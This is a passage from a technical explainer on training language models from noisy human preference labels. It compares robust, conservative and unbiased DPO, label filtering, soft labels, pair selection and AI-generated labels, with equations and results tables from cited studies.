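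Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose the assumed rate of wrong labels by trial. On HH-RLHF, with no added noise, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best accuracy on held-out labels with 0.1. This doesn't mean that 10% of the labels are wrong, because the held-out labels contain noise too, and a higher setting may do worse only because it produces extreme gaps on lopsided pairs.

### Evidence on smoothing

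In the film-review experiment with 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO scored as well as it had on clean labels, while conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. The methods ranked in the same order on HH-RLHF with Llama 2 7B, where robust DPO improved win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, ordinary DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%.

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, also found that smoothing hurt. They trained Zephyr-7B on a dataset with both human and GPT-4-Turbo labels, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. The table gives MT-Bench scores for training on the human labels. The starting model scored 6.75.

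| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.72 | 6.72 |
| 5% | 6.76 | 6.56 |
| 25% | 6.73 | 6.28 |
| 50% | 6.70 | 6.34 |
| 75% | 6.58 | 5.38 |

Training on GPT-4-Turbo labels gave the same pattern. Tuning beta at 5% flips improved both DPO and conservative DPO on the human labels, but DPO stayed ahead. However, DPO's score barely changed even when three quarters of the labels were wrong, so this test is a poor measure of tolerance to noise. It shows that conservative DPO made the model worse, but not that noise was the reason.

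### A loss that limits the influence of each label

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* provides a more sensitive test, along with a loss of its own. With g as the reward gap in favour of the recorded label, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,g}+a}{e^{\,g}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{e}{1-e}$$

If a preference label is flipped with probability e, the ordinary log-loss is −log[(1 − e)σ(g) + eσ(−g)], where σ is the logistic function and g is the model's reward gap between the response labelled as preferred and the other response. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 noise model gives the same formula. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this loss as biased because its average over noisy labels doesn't equal the clean DPO loss. But given unlimited labels and the right flip rate, it is smallest at the true gap, as is the robust DPO loss.

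The new loss usefully limits the influence of any one label. If the policy favours the better response by a gap of 3 and e is 0.2, the loss cuts the gradient weight of a mislabelled pair from 0.95 to 0.12 and that of a correctly labelled pair from 0.05 to 0.04. It also reduces the weight of honest minority votes, and of correct labels on pairs where the policy is confidently wrong, as much as it does for mislabelled pairs.

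The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with each loss, tuned the settings for each, and had GPT-5 compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's. The table gives win rates at three levels of added label flips.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% | 20% | 40% | Reddit summaries, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
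| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

In these tests, win rates fell as noise increased, and label smoothing gave almost no protection. When the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, robust and unbiased DPO lost 4 to 9 points, while ordinary DPO lost about 16. Unbiased DPO scored slightly higher than robust DPO in most comparisons, but it was no more resistant to noise. Another loss, Dr. DPO, beat both on summarisation at the highest noise level, with a win rate of 82.9%.

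Some of the improvement has little to do with handling flipped labels. On the summaries, IPO beat DPO by 14 points with no added noise, even though IPO doesn't correct for wrong labels. Ordinary DPO probably overfitted this dataset, so any loss that limited overfitting would have helped.

The same paper trained reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of 20 responses. With Llama, flipping 40% of labels lowered the ordinary reward model's results by 10 points on each task, a smaller drop than DPO's. With Qwen-3-1.7B, the reward model lost 18 to 20 points and DPO lost 17 to 19. Neither approach was consistently more robust. Picking from 20 responses also leaves out the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF.

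The paper also proves that overestimating the flip rate does no harm. Unlike the calculations above, the proof assumes that every pair has one certain right answer, which makes the ideal gap infinite. For a real 60/40 preference, assuming a flip rate of 0.4 makes the learned gap infinite even if no labels were flipped. The guarantee therefore covers which response is preferred, but not how strongly.

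That trade-off can be worthwhile when the error rate depends on the pair. In the earlier example, annotators often misjudged a technical answer, and the reward model wrongly ranked a simple answer above it. With an assumed flip rate of 0.4, the new loss ranks the technical answer first, ahead of the simple one by the true gap of 1. But it also makes the gap between the simple answer and the poor one infinite, when the true gap is 1. The method can remove a lasting error in the ranking, provided the majority of annotators is right on every pair.

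### Dropping labels that contradict similar examples

Pan and colleagues identify suspicious labels by comparing examples with one another. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of items with the lowest total penalty. It matches the labelled responses to the reward model's predictions. The penalty for a match is higher when the texts differ in meaning or when the label and the predicted score disagree.

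Full matching would force the model to fit every label. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen fraction of them and leaves out the worst matches, which are often labels that conflict with those of similar responses. The model learns from the rest, and the matching changes during training. The best fraction was roughly one minus the noise rate, so developers still need to estimate that rate.

On HelpSteer with added label flips, SelectiveRM reduced the reward model's squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. Most of the reduction came from leaving examples out, since a version that ignored similarity of meaning still reached 0.065. The best competing method reached 0.066. On a safety dataset, SelectiveRM reduced error by 24 to 30% with base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

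SelectiveRM suits mistakes scattered among mostly correct labels. Unlike a correction that uses one flip rate, it can handle errors that are more common on some prompts than others. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when wrong labels follow a systematic pattern. If most annotators reward length, labels that don't favour longer responses will tend to contradict those on similar examples, and SelectiveRM may discard them. It could also discard honest minority preferences.

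### Using the strength of a preference

Khorasani and colleagues ask for a wider gap on pairs that annotators felt strongly about, and adjust how sensitive the loss is for each prompt:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{g-\tau k}{q}\right)$$

In the loss, g is the implicit reward gap, k is the stated strength of the preference from 1 to 3, τ sets how much that strength matters, and q is a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. A larger q makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap reaches its target. The method estimates q by training five pilot policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and comparing each pilot's gaps on the remaining prompts with the stated strengths. A small network then learns to predict q from features of the prompt.

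The best version also divides each response's log-ratio by its length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, it beat DPO on 65.3% of 800 prompts, as judged by an automatic reward model. With q fixed at 1, it beat DPO on 56.6%. The learned scale seems to help, though each result comes from one training run.

It is doubtful that q measures annotator noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that stated strengths can determine a prompt's scale only when the prompt has several comparisons whose strengths don't fit together in a particular way. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data meet this condition. The researchers acknowledge that the network may instead detect difficult prompts or weaknesses in the pilot policies. They added no noise, so the gains don't show that the method raises a limit set by noisy labels.

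Ratings could in principle do more, because a rating gives the size of a preference directly. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add a second term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(g) + \frac{(\hat{g}-g)^2}{2V}$$

where ĝ is the difference between the two responses' ratings and V is the assumed variance of that difference. A small V places more trust in the ratings. Choices alone are an inefficient way to measure large gaps, since nearly everyone picks the same response. Known guarantees for learning from choices worsen exponentially as the range of rewards grows, whereas the guarantee for this loss worsens only polynomially when ratings are accurate.

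Viano and colleagues tested how much bad ratings reduce performance by swapping the two scores in 10% or 30% of pairs. They used a related loss that subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the DPO formula. Performance fell quickly when the level of trust in the ratings was set high, but hardly changed when it was set lower. In theory, too, the method should do about as well as DPO however bad the ratings are, but only if developers set the level of trust correctly.

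These ratings came from a language model, and the repeated ratings in PRISM suggest that human ratings may be much less consistent. If people did use a scale consistently, ratings could remove two lasting errors. They could restore the gaps that random flips shrink, and they could show when a minority cares far more than the majority. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant would get the higher average rating even though most votes go against it.

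### More labels per pair or more pairs

Suppose each annotator independently picks the better response with probability 0.7. A majority vote is then right 78.4% of the time with three annotators and 83.7% with five. But each extra vote uses money that could have bought a label on a new pair. The table compares three ways to allocate 30,000 labels, using the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule for random flips.

| Plan | Pairs | Correct labels | Equivalent clean pairs |
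|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 70% | 4,800 |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 78.4% | 3,200 |
| Majority of five | 6,000 | 83.7% | 2,700 |

When labelling errors are random, the best use of a fixed budget is to label many pairs once each, even though more of those labels are wrong than if each were a majority vote. The reward model or policy averages out mistakes across similar pairs, and a majority vote discards how closely the annotators were split. Taking the majority of three labels works equally well only if preparing a new pair costs about as much as labelling it once. Training on all three labels separately avoids most of the disadvantage of majority voting, but the data still covers fewer prompts.

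When mistakes depend on the pair, however, repeated votes can remove an error that persists however many pairs developers collect. In the example with the technical answer, single votes would always lead to the simple answer being ranked first. Majorities of five would still narrowly favour the simple answer, but majorities of eleven would favour the technical one. Collecting this many votes is expensive, and it doesn't correct biases that annotators share.

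### What majority votes erase and soft labels keep

Majority voting treats every minority vote as a mistake. If the 60/40 split on the necklace pair reflects lasting tastes, a majority of five picks the long answer 68% of the time. With beta at 0.1 and equal starting odds, a policy trained on those majorities would favour the long answer by about 2,100 to 1, compared with 58 to 1 for one trained on individual votes. With larger panels, the recorded labels become almost unanimous, and the preference of the other 40% disappears from the data.

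A soft label keeps the vote share as the training target. If s is the share of votes for the first response and g is its reward gap over the second, the loss is

$$-s\log\sigma(g)-(1-s)\log\sigma(-g)$$

With soft labels, a 3–2 vote gives a target reward gap of 0.41 and a 4–1 vote a gap of 1.39, whereas majority voting makes the two pairs identical. Conservative DPO uses the same formula but gives every pair the same soft label, 1 − e, where e is the assumed rate of flipped labels, so it treats contested and obvious pairs alike. Soft labels still need regularisation, because a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of the true share and a 5–0 vote gives an infinite target gap.

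Soft labels preserve how divided people are, but not who preferred which answer or how strongly. With a small beta, the policy still gives the majority's answer almost every time.

### Filtering and choosing pairs

Filtering removes pairs after annotators have judged them. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that it helped when errors were concentrated in pairs of similar quality, but not when every label was equally likely to be flipped. Filtering can also strengthen a bias that annotators share. A filter that keeps only pairs on which annotators agree will keep many where they agreed for a bad reason, and will remove the contested pairs that would have shown differences in taste.

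Developers can also choose which pairs of responses to have labelled. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating many responses to each prompt and asking people to compare only the most informative pairs, since generating a response usually costs much less than a human judgement. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO policy falls short of the best one, and choose pairs to minimise a quantity that appears in both. In tests on film reviews and HH-RLHF, their method made better use of a fixed number of labels than common ways of choosing pairs.

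Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one label gives about a reward gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. A label on an evenly split pair is therefore about five times as informative as one on a 95/5 pair. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, it is about 20 times as informative, because flips remove a larger share of the information from labels on lopsided pairs. The best pairs to label also depend on which responses the trained policy is likely to produce.

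The theoretical value of close pairs appears to conflict with the benefits of filtering, which discards them. The theory assumes a simple policy fitted to many labels, where each label on a close pair helps to measure the gap between the two responses. Gao, Alon and Metzler trained networks on single labels, where a wrong label on a close pair may do more harm than a correct one does good. Han and colleagues do not model wrong labels, so their method reduces the data needed when the Bradley-Terry model holds but does not protect against biased annotators.

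### AI labels, rubrics and automatic checks

Language models can label pairs cheaply and more consistently than people, but consistency can make a bias worse. In the earlier example of length bias, 55% of people chose the long answer even though the short one was better. An AI judge with the same bias and no randomness would choose the long answer every time, so asking it five times wouldn't help. Its labels would be perfectly predictable, so the label ceiling would be 100%, but a policy trained on them would almost never give the better answer.

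Devanathan and colleagues compared human labels with labels from GPT-4-Turbo. With default settings, DPO scored 6.99 on MT-Bench after training on the GPT-4-Turbo labels and 6.72 after training on the human ones. The judge was GPT-4, which might favour a model trained on labels from a related model, so three people also compared the responses without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the model trained on AI labels for 63 prompts and the model trained on human labels for 46, with 51 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

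The advantage of AI labels also depended on tuning. When Devanathan and colleagues tuned beta for the human labels, the score rose to 7.18, above the untuned result for AI labels. With IPO, human labels did better even at default settings. These results suggest that AI labels can be a workable substitute on general prompts, but they don't show that AI labels contain less error. GPT-4's errors can also be systematic, as when it favoured long summaries in Rafailov and colleagues' tests.

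A written rubric reduces disagreement by specifying what judges should value. A rule that simple questions deserve fewer than 100 words would lead judges to choose the short answer in the necklace pair, although 60% of people prefer the long one. The labels would be more consistent because the rule's author had chosen for everyone. That is appropriate when a developer has a clear requirement, such as citing sources. In Ball's CAPE experiments, models trained with DPO broke far fewer rules when they learned from verdicts on those rules than when they learned from annotators' votes, but the test measured compliance with the same rules. Rubrics learned from human preferences, like those of Lv and colleagues, can inherit the biases in those preferences.

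Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a final answer with a known solution, don't depend on anyone's opinion, so they can correct a mistake that every annotator makes. But a strict marking program can reject right answers because of their format, as happened in Li's experiments, and training on its scores would reward formatting as well as correct mathematics.

Automatic checks cannot settle most disagreements about chat responses. Errors played a part in only a minority of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied, so even a perfect fact-checker would leave most of them unresolved. An automatic check can verify the facts in a response about gold and silver, but people still have to say how long they want the explanation to be.
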